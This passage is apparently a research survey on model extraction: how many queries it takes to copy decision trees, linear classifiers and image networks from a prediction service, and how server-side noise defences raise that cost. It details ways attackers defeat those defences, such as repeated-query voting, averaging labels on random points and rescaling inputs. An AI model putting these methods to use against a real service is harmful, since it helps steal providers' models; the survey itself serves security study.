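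This protection can require many more labels than passive learning. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the proven bound allows up to 200 times as many. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for choosing p that needs no fixed minimum and is never much worse than passive learning. But in the agnostic case, any learner must still, in the worst case, query a share of the inputs proportional to the best hypothesis's error.

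*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives an algorithm that does not keep a version space. For each new input, the algorithm compares the hypothesis that best fits the earlier labels with the best-fitting hypothesis that labels the new input differently. If the two fit almost equally well, it requests the label.

### Extracting decision trees without leaf identifiers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this approach to copy decision trees from their labels alone. Path finding, the earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, requires a service that reports which leaf an input reaches and accepts inputs with missing features, and few services do both.

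The attacker first trains a tree on a small set of random inputs labeled by the target. For each further random input, the attacker modifies the current tree so that it gives this input a different label, and measures how much the error on earlier answers rises. The attacker always sends the query if the rise is below a cut-off, and otherwise sends it only with some probability.

| Data set | Target's accuracy | Path-finding queries | Importance-weighted queries | Copy's accuracy |
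|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Steak | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |
| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |

On the two data sets that took the most queries, extraction using labels alone took about 13 times as many queries as path finding. For the Adult tree, this raises the cost of extraction at the Amazon rate from $1.83 to $24.42, which is still cheap.

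The cut-off may explain much of the increase. After n inputs, it is

√(c ln n/(n − 1)) + c ln n/(n − 1),

and Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite c = 8 from earlier experiments with decision trees. With that value, the cut-off is a rise of 29 percentage points after 1,000 inputs and 3.1 points after 100,000. Changing the label of a leaf that receives 1% of the inputs can raise the error by only about one point. The attacker would therefore query every input that reaches this leaf until about 1.1 million inputs had gone by. For a tree with many small leaves, the method would be almost the same as querying at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report how many random queries would produce an equally good copy, so the table does not show that choosing queries saved any.

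The Steak result is hard to explain because the copy learned only from the target's answers, yet its accuracy is 21 percentage points higher. A simpler tree can smooth out a few of the target's mistakes, which might explain the small gain on Iris, but smoothing is unlikely to produce a gap this large. If both accuracies were measured on the same test inputs and true labels, the two trees disagree on at least 21% of those inputs, so the copy is a poor match for the target. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not comment on the result, and the figures are the same in their preprint and published paper. The row may contain an error, and it is not good evidence that the method needs fewer queries than path finding.

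The other rows list accuracy instead of agreement with the target, so the quality of those copies is also uncertain. On Adult, which has two classes, the copy and the target could agree on 61.4% to 99% of test inputs. The attacker drew queries uniformly at random instead of from real data, so the theory's guarantees apply to uniform inputs rather than to the test inputs.

Stronger guarantees exist for some trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns trees over yes-or-no features from constructed queries. It needs a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε, where ε is the error under uniform inputs. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first active learning algorithm for discrete data whose error is at most 1 + α times that of the best classifier in the class,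 for a chosen α > 0. If the attacker's class contains the target, the best error is zero, so the copy must match the target on the whole pool to meet this guarantee.

### Why the bounds say little about deep networks

Disagreement-based learning saves labels only when earlier answers determine the labels of new inputs. A large neural network can usually fit all the earlier answers and still give a new input either label, so CAL would find disagreement about every input and query them all. Networks that differ from the target on only a tiny share r of the data can still disagree about any given input, so the ratio Pr[DIS(B(r))]/r in the disagreement coefficient is 1/r, its largest possible value. The active bound is then no better than the passive one.

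The passive bound is not informative either. The VC dimension of common network designs grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a million weights and an error of 0.01, d/ε is at least on the order of 100 million labels, or $10,000 at the Amazon rate. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples, as in the house-number attack with 250 labels. The VC dimension does not reflect the structure of the images or the tendency of training to find some networks rather than others. Hanneke's 2025 result covers networks of a fixed size in principle, but its leading term also grows with the VC dimension.

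CAL and DHM also face a computational problem, because they assume a training method that finds a hypothesis with the fewest possible errors. This is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with many features when no classifier fits every label, and ordinary network training doesn't guarantee it. If training fails to find a network that gives an input the other label, the attacker cannot conclude that none exists. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the effect of a single query on the set of possible networks is very complicated to analyse, and leave it to future work.

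## How wrong answers from the server raise the query count

A provider can defend a model by deliberately returning some wrong labels. The attacker then faces label noise, which active-learning researchers have studied extensively. The defence also makes the service worse for customers, who receive the same wrong labels unless the provider can tell them apart from attackers. The defence's effect on the query count depends on which answers are wrong and on whether a repeated query gets a new answer.

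### Repeating each query and taking a vote

Suppose the server returns a wrong label with probability at most ρ, which is below 1/2, and makes a fresh random choice every time. The attacker can then send each query several times and keep the most frequent label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove how many repeats are enough:

1. The attacker takes a learner that needs q queries when every answer is right and that fails with probability at most δ. Instead of sending each query once, the attacker sends it r times.
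2. On average, at least (1 − ρ)r of the r answers are right. The vote can go wrong only if the number of right answers falls short of this average by (1/2 − ρ)r or more. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent outcomes strays from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8).
3. The probability that at least one of the q votes goes wrong is at most q times as large. It is no more than δ if r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ).

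The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

8q/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ)

queries in total. For the nine-cent attack, q is 900. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, each query needs about 1,960 repeats, so the total is about 1.8 million queries, or $176 at the Amazon rate. The bound is loose, however. A normal approximation to the number of right answers suggests that about 360 repeats would do, for a total of 324,000 queries.

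### Searching without settling each answer

Voting wastes queries because it makes the attacker nearly certain of each answer before asking the next question. A noise-tolerant version of Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional searches avoids this by keeping a probability for every possible direction of the weights and never ruling any out. Each query splits the total probability in half. The attacker then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − ρ) and those on the other side by 2ρ.

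The same idea works for a threshold between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.4, the learner queries 0.5 and receives +1, which makes it 60% likely that the threshold is below 0.5. The learner then queries 0.417, which now splits the probability in half. If the answer there is −1, the next halfway point is 0.486, almost back at 0.5. A wrong answer only delays the search, because later answers can outweigh it.

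In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, this algorithm copied the 64-feature digit classifier to within 0.0001 at ρ = 0.4, using 36,546 queries that cost $3.65. That is about 40 times the 900 queries the ellipsoid method needed without noise. According to Chen and colleagues, the ellipsoid method fails even with a little noise, because a wrong answer makes it discard the true classifier. They also compared their algorithm with two-dimensional searches that use voting. With 1,000 features and equal numbers of queries, their algorithm's error was about 10 times smaller when the noise was very low and about 1,000 times smaller at ρ = 0.2. The algorithm requires ρ as an input, which an attacker could estimate by repeating a single query.

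Information theory leaves little room for improvement. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit, but an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits. Identifying the digit classifier to this precision takes about 841 bits, so any method needs roughly 29,000 such answers. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates, next to the voting bound for q = 900 and δ = 0.05.

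| Share of wrong answers | Repeats per query in the voting bound | Total queries in the voting bound | Approximate minimum for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 123 | 110,000 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 218 | 196,000 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 490 | 441,000 | 7,100 |
| 40% | 1,960 | 1.8 million | 29,000 |
| 45% | 7,838 | 7.1 million | 116,000 |

Independent errors are therefore a poor defence for a linear classifier. Even if the server gives customers the wrong label 40% of the time, the copy costs less than four dollars. Choosing queries also remains worthwhile. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* shows that active learning keeps its advantage over random examples under this kind of noise if the star number is well below (1 − 2ρ)d/ε, whereas without noise the threshold is d/ε.

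### A fresh classifier for every query

Voting fails if the errors are concentrated on the points the attacker queries. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence for linear classifiers that concentrates errors in this way. The server learns a distribution of accurate classifiers, draws a new one for each query and returns its label. Nearly all of these classifiers agree on points far from the decision boundary, but the label returned for a point close to it is almost random.

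Suppose each drawn weight vector is the target's weight vector, scaled to length 1, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. For an input of length 1 at distance t from the boundary, the probability of a wrong label is Φ(−t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.01, this probability rises from less than one in a million at a distance of 0.05 to 16% at 0.01, 46% at 0.001 and 49.6% at 0.0001. With 64 features, inputs in random directions typically lie about 0.125 from the boundary, and only 2.5% of them get the wrong label.

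Efficient queries get much less reliable answers, because a search that halves the remaining possibilities soon uses only inputs very close to the boundary. At a distance of 0.0001 from the boundary, the voting bound is about 1.2 million repeats of a single query.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the defence on the inputs that the two-dimensional searches construct. They drew 1,000 classifiers for each input and compared their labels with the target's. On average, close to half the labels were wrong, and on some inputs more than half can be. A majority vote on those inputs gives the wrong label, and the attacker cannot tell which inputs they are. Neither voting nor the noise-tolerant search could recover the classifier.

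In the simple case above, even an attacker who models the noise cannot restore the original efficiency. If two targets have weight vectors a distance ε apart, their probabilities of returning +1 differ by at most about 0.4ε/σ on any input of length 1. Telling them apart therefore takes on the order of (σ/ε)² answers once ε is well below σ, so each tenfold reduction in error multiplies the number of queries by about 100. Without this noise near the boundary, the number of queries grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks, and the same reduction adds about 209 queries to the lower bound for 64 features.

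### Averaging labels on random points

The same defence did not stop an attacker who sent random queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues broke it with a method that makes no attempt to find the boundary:

1. The attacker draws inputs uniformly from all directions and has each one labelled once.
2. The attacker multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results.
3. The direction of this average is the estimate of the target's weights.

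Suppose the target's weights point along the first axis. When a label is correct, the product of the query and its label has a positive first coordinate. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the first coordinate of the average is also positive. The other coordinates are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average towards zero. The attacker can also use the length of the average, since an unexpectedly short one indicates that the answers are noisier than assumed.

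This attack took up to 10,000 queries to reach a distance of about 0.1 and about 10 million to reach 0.001, which would cost $1 and $1,000 at the Amazon rate. These figures are only rough guides, because the proven bound grows as 1/ε², which would make the second count 10,000 times the first rather than 1,000 times. If the count grew at that rate from 10 million, a distance of 0.0001 would take about a billion queries and cost $100,000, compared with nine cents when the server always answers correctly.

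The defence therefore forces an attacker to make many queries to get a very precise copy, but a usable copy still takes few. At a distance of 0.1, the copy and the target disagree on about 3% of inputs if all directions are equally likely.

*An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) proves that an active learner's error can still fall faster than a passive learner's when labels become less reliable towards the boundary. If error counts mistakes against the noisy labels, misplacing the boundary adds little to it where those labels are nearly random, but the same misplacement counts in full for an attacker who wants the target's exact boundary.

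### Noise in numerical answers

Independent noise can hurt the attacker more when the server returns numbers than when it returns labels. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares the two cases. For a linear classifier copied from n random queries, the error falls in proportion to 1/n even if the server flips labels independently, as long as it flips fewer than half.

For a numerical function of one feature with a limited slope, the squared error after n queries falls as 1/n² without noise but only as n^(−2/3) when the noise has a fixed variance. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.0001 requires 100 exact answers or a million noisy ones. Provably, no way of choosing queries improves on the noisy rate.

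In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many queries an attacker needs to cancel noise in the server's answers when copying a neural network. Their defence adds normally distributed noise to the raw class scores that the server returns to suspicious accounts. The target sorted small photographs into 100 categories with 64.0% accuracy, which the noise reduced to 47.2%. The attacker had 25,000 unlabelled photographs and averaged the answers to repeated queries.

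| Queries per photograph | Total queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 200,000 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 400,000 | 60.4% |

Without the defence, the copy reached 60.5%, so removing almost all of the noise took 16 times as many queries. Even with one query per photograph, the copy was more accurate than the noisy answers it learned from, because training on many photographs averages out some of the noise. Voting was less effective when the server returned only labels. Sending 64 queries per photograph, or 1.6 million in total, raised the copy's accuracy from 44.9% to 56.0%.

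The errors were again more common on uncertain inputs. The server changed the label of 72.8% of the photographs in the fifth with the smallest gap between the top two scores, compared with 42.6% overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore expect that querying uncertain inputs would not help, but did not test this. They also prove that no method of combining M answers to the same query beats averaging in the worst case. This result covers only the scores for one input, and they leave open how many queries it takes to copy a whole model under such noise.

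Two experiments on networks that classify the nodes of a graph had contrasting results. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the proposed attack still outperformed the alternatives when the server flipped 10% of its labels. In *ADAGE* (2025), where the defense changes labels or adds noise to the network's internal representations, an attacker who sent each query up to 200 times gained almost no benefit. If the server had flipped labels independently 40% of the time, a majority vote over 200 answers would have been right more than 99% of the time, so the perturbations must have been stronger than that or not independent.

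### Errors that stay the same

A server can defeat both voting and averaging by always giving the same wrong answer to the same input. In the photograph experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues also generated the noise from the input, so that every repeat returned identical scores. Sixteen queries per photograph then gave an accuracy of 50.3%, no better than a single query.

The attacker can respond by sending slightly different inputs that should have the same label. For a halfspace this is easy, because x and 1.001x always lie on the same side of the boundary. If the server's noise depends on the exact input, each rescaled copy gets a new random error and voting works again.

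A server that shifts its decision boundary adds no random error for the attacker to average out. Wang, Yang and Ding show that if the server moves a linear classifier's boundary by a fixed amount, the copy's error relative to the original stays at about the share of labels the shift changes, however many random queries the attacker sends. But customers get the same shifted labels, so the attacker still obtains an accurate copy of the service they use.

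A related defence, tested on a hate-speech detector, raised the score of whichever class was most common among the queries. Copies trained with 1,000 to 5,000 queries assigned almost every comment to that class. Randomly shuffling the scores of some answers barely hindered the attacker.

Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, combine fixed errors with errors near the boundary. They study services that predict costs and return the decision with the lowest predicted cost, such as which videos to recommend, and show that ordinary classification is a special case. When an input lies close to the boundary between several decisions, the server picks one at random and stores the choice. It gives the same answer for every input near that boundary with the same competing decisions, so slightly altering an input no longer helps the attacker.

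Elmachtoub and colleagues tested a defence that alters some of the server's answers against attackers with up to 3,000 queries. Without the defence, attackers who queried near the boundary, at random, or with an even mix of the two all ended with almost no error. With it, all three had larger errors at 3,000 queries, and the mixed strategy did best or nearly best. In a separate comparison, the defence hurt the attacker who queried closest to the boundary most. Errors still fell as the query budget grew, but all of these attackers treated the altered answers as correct. They leave attackers who model the defence to future work.

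## Natural, augmented and synthesized queries against neural networks

No useful query bound covers deep networks, so estimates of how many queries it takes to copy one come from experiments. Their budgets range from 30 queries to 30 million, and much of the difference depends on where the attacker gets the inputs. Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by how the attacker's data relate to the target's training data. An attacker can submit existing photographs, alter a few examples or generate images.

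Most of the experiments below copy a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Its training set has 50,000 images, a useful reference point for the query budgets.

### Photographs unrelated to the task

A prediction service labels any input. A model that recognises facial expressions, for example, returns an expression even for a photograph of a bridge, and that label reveals a little about how the model works. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tested whether enough irrelevant images, labelled this way, could replace relevant ones.

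They sent each target 3,420,662 photographs from two public collections, ImageNet and COCO, and kept only the label it returned. They then used these image-label pairs to train a substitute, starting from a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs or, for facial expressions, to recognise faces. For comparison, they trained other substitutes on a smaller set of relevant images, also labelled by the target. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

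| Task | Target | Copy from unrelated photographs | Copy from relevant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Nine kinds of object | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Pedestrian crossings in satellite images | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Microsoft's emotion-recognition service | 35.1% | 34.1% | 35.4% |

"Unrelated" describes the second row only loosely, because ImageNet contains many photographs of animals and vehicles, which the object classifier recognises. Facial expressions are a stronger test, and on that task the copy fell 5.7 percentage points short of its target. Correia-Silva and colleagues also point out that all their tasks had few classes.

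The attack on Microsoft's service cost $342 and took almost four days. The service required the position of a face in each picture, so the attackers marked the whole of every photograph as a face. The relevant images did slightly better with 65,660 queries, which cost $6.57. However, the service was right on only about a third of the test images, so similar accuracy is weak evidence of a good copy. Two models that are each right 35% of the time could in principle disagree on every image.

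Unrelated images work less well when they look very different from the target's data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with similar photographs from a related dataset produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, but pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%.

### Altered versions of a few seed images

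An attacker with only a few relevant images can make more by altering them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed a method called Jacobian-based augmentation, which uses the current substitute to decide how to alter each image:

1. The attacker collects a few seed images, such as ten of each digit, and queries the target for their labels.
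2. The attacker trains a substitute on all the images labelled so far.
3. For each image, the attacker calculates how the substitute's score for the image's label would change if each pixel became brighter. These rates of change form a row of the substitute's Jacobian matrix.
4. The attacker moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the score, queries the target on the new image, and returns to step 2.

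If x is the original image, y its label and F_y the substitute's score for that label, the new image is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x).

With a step λ of 0.1 and brightness measured from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.40 moves to 0.50 if brightening it raises the score, and to 0.30 if it lowers it. The method is meant to query in the directions in which the model's output changes most. The attacker calculates these directions on the substitute, so each new image takes only one query.

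Each round doubles the number of images. Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and ran six rounds, which took 6,400 queries. Their target, a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, was 94.97% accurate. The substitute's accuracy rose from 18.70% with the 100 seed images alone to 67.00% after six rounds. When they started instead with 150 images from the standard test set for handwritten digits, the substitute reached 81.20% after 9,600 queries.

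These copies would be poor replacements for the target, but Papernot and colleagues made them to fool it. They altered test images until the substitute misclassified them, then sent them to MetaMind. With the larger alterations they tried, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the better substitute and 78.72% of those made with the other. In a similar test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy fooled the target about as often as substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. Fooling a model can therefore take far fewer queries than copying it well enough to replace it.

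Because the set doubles each round, ten rounds from 100 seeds would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues reduce this number by altering only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round after the first few rounds, which they found did not significantly reduce the substitute's accuracy. If the attacker doubles the set three times and then adds 400 images in each of the remaining seven rounds, the total is 3,600 queries.

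Augmentation did much worse on harder tasks. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran six rounds of augmentation, starting from 100 relevant images. The copies reached 62.65% accuracy on pictures of clothing, 25.11% on CIFAR-10 and 17.16% on house numbers, and more rounds did not help. They attribute this partly to the new images staying too similar to the starting images.

However, their test did not exactly repeat the original. As written, their formula moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the substitute's confidence in the label, the opposite of the original rule. The direction may matter, since Papernot and colleagues got better copies when they switched it periodically.

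### Why random noise usually fails

The simplest way to make inputs without any data is to choose every pixel at random. This works for linear classifiers, as the averaging attack in the previous section showed, but seldom for deep networks. When Kariyappa and colleagues queried targets with uniform noise, the copies scored 18.61% on traffic signs and 10.00% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so a model that gives every image the same label would also score 10%. Papernot and colleagues had earlier tried normally distributed noise on digits, and their substitutes failed to learn from it.

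Random-noise images are nearly identical at any scale larger than a few pixels. If each pixel's brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, the average over a square of 8 by 8 pixels is 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.036. In a photograph, the same square might be almost black or almost white. Image classifiers respond mainly to edges and shapes that extend over many pixels. Noise contains hardly any of these, so a classifier is likely to put most noise images into one or a few classes.

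A target's answers carry little information when nearly all of them are the same label. If a target with ten classes gives one label to 99% of noise images and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, each answer carries about 0.11 bits on average, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten labels were equally common. An attacker would need about 30 times as many queries to learn the same amount.

The other problem is that noise lies far from real inputs, and more queries do not solve it. A linear classifier applies the same weights everywhere, so weights learned from noise also give the right labels on real data. In a deep network, many of the units that distinguish a cat from a dog may be inactive on noise, so the labels give no information about them. Conversely, in the clothing-classifier experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, copies trained on real images matched the target much less often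 on random images than on real ones.

House numbers are an exception, because noise alone gave copies with 77.68% accuracy in tests by Kariyappa and colleagues and over 84% in tests by Truong and colleagues. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is simpler for a network to learn, but that does not explain why noise failed on handwritten digits in tests by Papernot and colleagues.

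### Training a generator to find disagreements

Data-free extraction replaces fixed noise with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues developed versions of it at about the same time. Both start with an untrained generator and an untrained substitute, and repeat the following steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
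2. The attacker sends them to the target and also runs them through the substitute, then measures how much the two sets of outputs differ.
3. The attacker adjusts the substitute to reduce the difference.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator to increase it, so that the next images expose mistakes the substitute still makes.

Step 4 is difficult because the attacker has to know how the difference would change if the image changed. The attacker can calculate the substitute's contribution, but not the target's, because that would require the target's weights. Both attacks estimate it with extra queries. The attacker shifts the image x by a small distance ε in a random direction u, queries the target again, and sees whether the difference L has grown. For an image with d pixel values, the estimated gradient is

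g = d · (L(x + εu) − L(x))/ε · u,

averaged over m random directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, whereas the generator has millions of parameters. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient only for the image, and works out the effect on the generator's parameters without queries.

For each batch that trains the generator, both attacks use five to train the substitute. A generator image takes m + 1 queries and a substitute image takes one, so a round with batches of B images takes

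B(m + 1 + 5)

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used m = 10 and B = 128, which gives 2,048 queries a round. Their budget of 30 million paid for about 14,600 rounds, and only 31% of the queries went directly to training the substitute. Truong and colleagues used a single direction and batches of 256, which raised that share to 71%.

A single random direction is a very poor estimate of the gradient, since it is almost perpendicular to the true one. But the estimate always points towards more disagreement, and over many rounds this was enough. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. When they reversed the direction at random half the time, accuracy never exceeded 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues, by contrast, got worse copies on CIFAR-10 with one direction than with ten, so the best number of directions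 seems to depend on other details of the attack.

| Target | Attack | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Truong and colleagues | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| House numbers | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |

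At the Amazon rate, 20 million queries would cost $2,000. The query count is 400 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set, and it leaves out the queries an attacker would use to find good settings. Truong and colleagues name this omission as a limitation because early tests suggested that the results are sensitive to those settings.

Gradient estimation accounts for little of this budget. According to *MEGEX* (2021), an attacker who received exact gradients from the service, as some explanation tools provide, would still need six-sevenths as many queries per round as the attack by Truong and colleagues. Most of the 20 million queries were used to label about 14 million generated images for training the substitute. Natural images were far more efficient. Kariyappa and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets, an earlier attack that uses natural photographs, with the 50,000 training images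 of CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, and obtained a copy with 82.56% accuracy. Their own attack used 600 times as many queries to gain about seven percentage points.

Both attacks also need the probability of every class, not just a label. Truong and colleagues convert these probabilities back into the target's raw scores. The logarithm of a probability equals the raw score minus a constant that differs from image to image. In the networks they tested, the raw scores for an image averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. Without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

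*CaBaGe* (2024) describes later attempts to use fewer queries or to work with only labels. One of them, DisGUIDE, trains two substitutes and rewards the generator for producing images on which they disagree. The attacker can calculate that disagreement without querying the target.

Larger images remained a problem. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, ran five attacks of this type on classifiers for 200 bird species and 67 kinds of indoor scene. Without real images, the attacks took 1.6 to 5.8 million queries and reached only 49% to 56% accuracy. Training collapsed in one to four of every ten runs. After a collapse, the attacker has to start again with new queries, because the queries depend on the state of the generator. Giving the attacks 10,000 relevant photographs reduced the number of queries by a factor of about three to five.

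### Generators trained in advance

Since about 2025, attackers have been able to skip training a generator because public image models such as Stable Diffusion can already produce realistic pictures without any queries to the target. Recent experiments therefore use far fewer queries, though it is less clear how much the copies learn from the target.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompt an image-generation service with "a photo of a" followed by the name of each class. They first train the substitute on these pictures, using the requested class as the label. They then send some of the pictures to the target, once each, and train the substitute further on the labels the target returns. With 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the substitute reached 81.51% accuracy, compared with 93.92% for the target. Attacks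 that train their own generators reached between 10% and 13% with the same number of queries.

The substitute was already 80.6% accurate before the first query. The 5,000 labels added about one percentage point, and 200,000 raised accuracy only to 87.86%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Shi and colleagues report 73.64% accuracy from 30 queries (three per class), which can hardly have taught the substitute much about the target. These results show that someone who knows the class names can train a fairly good classifier without stealing anything. The accuracy figures do not show whether the substitute also reproduces the target's mistakes.

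The target's answers mattered more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There the substitute's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 60.51% with 150,000 queries, while the target had 79.89%. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber also used Stable Diffusion images in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) and reached up to about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 45,000 labels.

The attack by Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, uses the target's answers to decide which pictures to generate. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a code of 16,384 numbers. The attacker searches a small, randomly chosen part of the space of codes for pictures that leave the target undecided between classes:

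1. A statistical model, fitted to the answers so far, predicts which code will make the target most uncertain.
2. The attacker generates a cluster of pictures from slightly different versions of that code and sends them all to the target.
3. The answers go into the substitute's training set and update the statistical model.

Thesia and Suthar argue that an untrained generator wastes its first few thousand queries on images that look like noise, which they call the cold-start problem. With access to probabilities, their attack agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on 58.3% of test images after 2,000 queries, compared with 33.5% for their version of Truong and colleagues' attack. After 100,000 queries the lead had almost disappeared, at 88.5% to 87.8%, although on CIFAR-100 a lead of 18 percentage points remained. A few thousand wasted queries are a serious loss for an attacker who can send only 10,000,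 but they account for almost none of a 20-million-query budget.

They also report an agreement of 41.5% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries for targets that return only labels. It is unclear what guided the search in those runs. The search maximises the entropy of the target's output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A single label always has zero entropy, so every picture would score the same.

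### Comparing the budgets

The table lists one result for each kind of query. The last column gives accuracy, except for Thesia and Suthar, who report agreement.

| Source of queries | Attacker starts with | Queries | Output read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs (Correia-Silva and colleagues) | 3.4 million photographs and a pretrained network | 3.4 million | Label | 94.0% on nine kinds of object (target 95.3%) |
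| Augmented seeds (Papernot and colleagues) | 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | Label | 67.0% on digits (target 94.97%) |
| Generator trained during the attack (Truong and colleagues) | No images | 20 million | Probabilities | 88.1% on CIFAR-10 (target 95.5%) |
| Pretrained generator with class names (Shi and colleagues) | An image service and the class names | 5,000 | Label | 81.5% on CIFAR-10 (target 93.9%; 80.6% with no queries) |
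| Pretrained generator with a search (Thesia and Suthar) | Stable Diffusion | 100,000 | Probabilities | 88.5% agreement on CIFAR-10 |

These rows are not directly comparable because the targets differ in accuracy and design, some substitutes were pretrained on millions of photographs, and probabilities give more information than labels.

The same attack can give very different results when different researchers run it. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Thesia and Suthar report 87.8% agreement for that attack with 100,000. When the target model returns only labels, Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% agreement after 2,000 queries, while Shi and colleagues measured 10.51% accuracy after 5,000, barely better than guessing. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack of Kariyappa and colleagues without access to its code, they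 reached 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half the original 89.85%.

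## How the attacker's own data reduces the number of queries

Two attacks on about equally accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers produced copies with almost the same accuracy, although one used 80,000 times as many queries as the other. The data-free attack by Truong and colleagues started with no images and reached 88.1% with 20 million queries. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues started with all 50,000 of the target's training images, without the labels, and reached 87.98% with 250 queries. A low query count may therefore reflect the data the attacker already had.

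Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by the attacker's data, the detail in the target's answers, and whether the copy had the same design as the target. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks within the same combination are comparable. No combination covered more than 11 papers. Most attacks with real images used 0.01 to 1 query per image in the target's training set, whereas data-free attacks typically used at least 100 per image.

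### Learning from images the attacker never sends

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues used a method called MixMatch, which works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sends a small number of images to the target and records the answers.
2. The substitute guesses labels for the remaining images.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on both the answers and the guesses. Training also uses altered versions of the images, such as shifted or cropped ones, which should keep the same label.
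4. As the substitute improves, so do its guesses, and training continues with the better ones.

The table shows the accuracy of the copies on CIFAR-10, where the target had 95.75%.

| Queries | Copy trained on the answers only | Copy also trained on unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

With 250 queries, the unlabelled images added almost 35 percentage points, and the copy was better than one trained on 4,000 answers alone. With 4,000 queries, the images added only about seven points, because the attacker had less left to learn from them.

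Jagielski and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet classifier trained on 1 billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet's public training set and queried the target with about 130,000 of them. To learn from the rest, the attacker rotated each photograph by a multiple of 90 degrees and trained the substitute to recognise the rotation, which requires no labels. For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues trained models on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target. The results below are for the larger of two substitute designs and count a label as matched if it is among the model's five best guesses.

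| Labels for the 130,000 photographs | Rotation training | Accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own | No | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| The target's answers | No | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| ImageNet's own | Yes | 85.10% | 86.29% |
| The target's answers | Yes | 86.17% | 88.16% |

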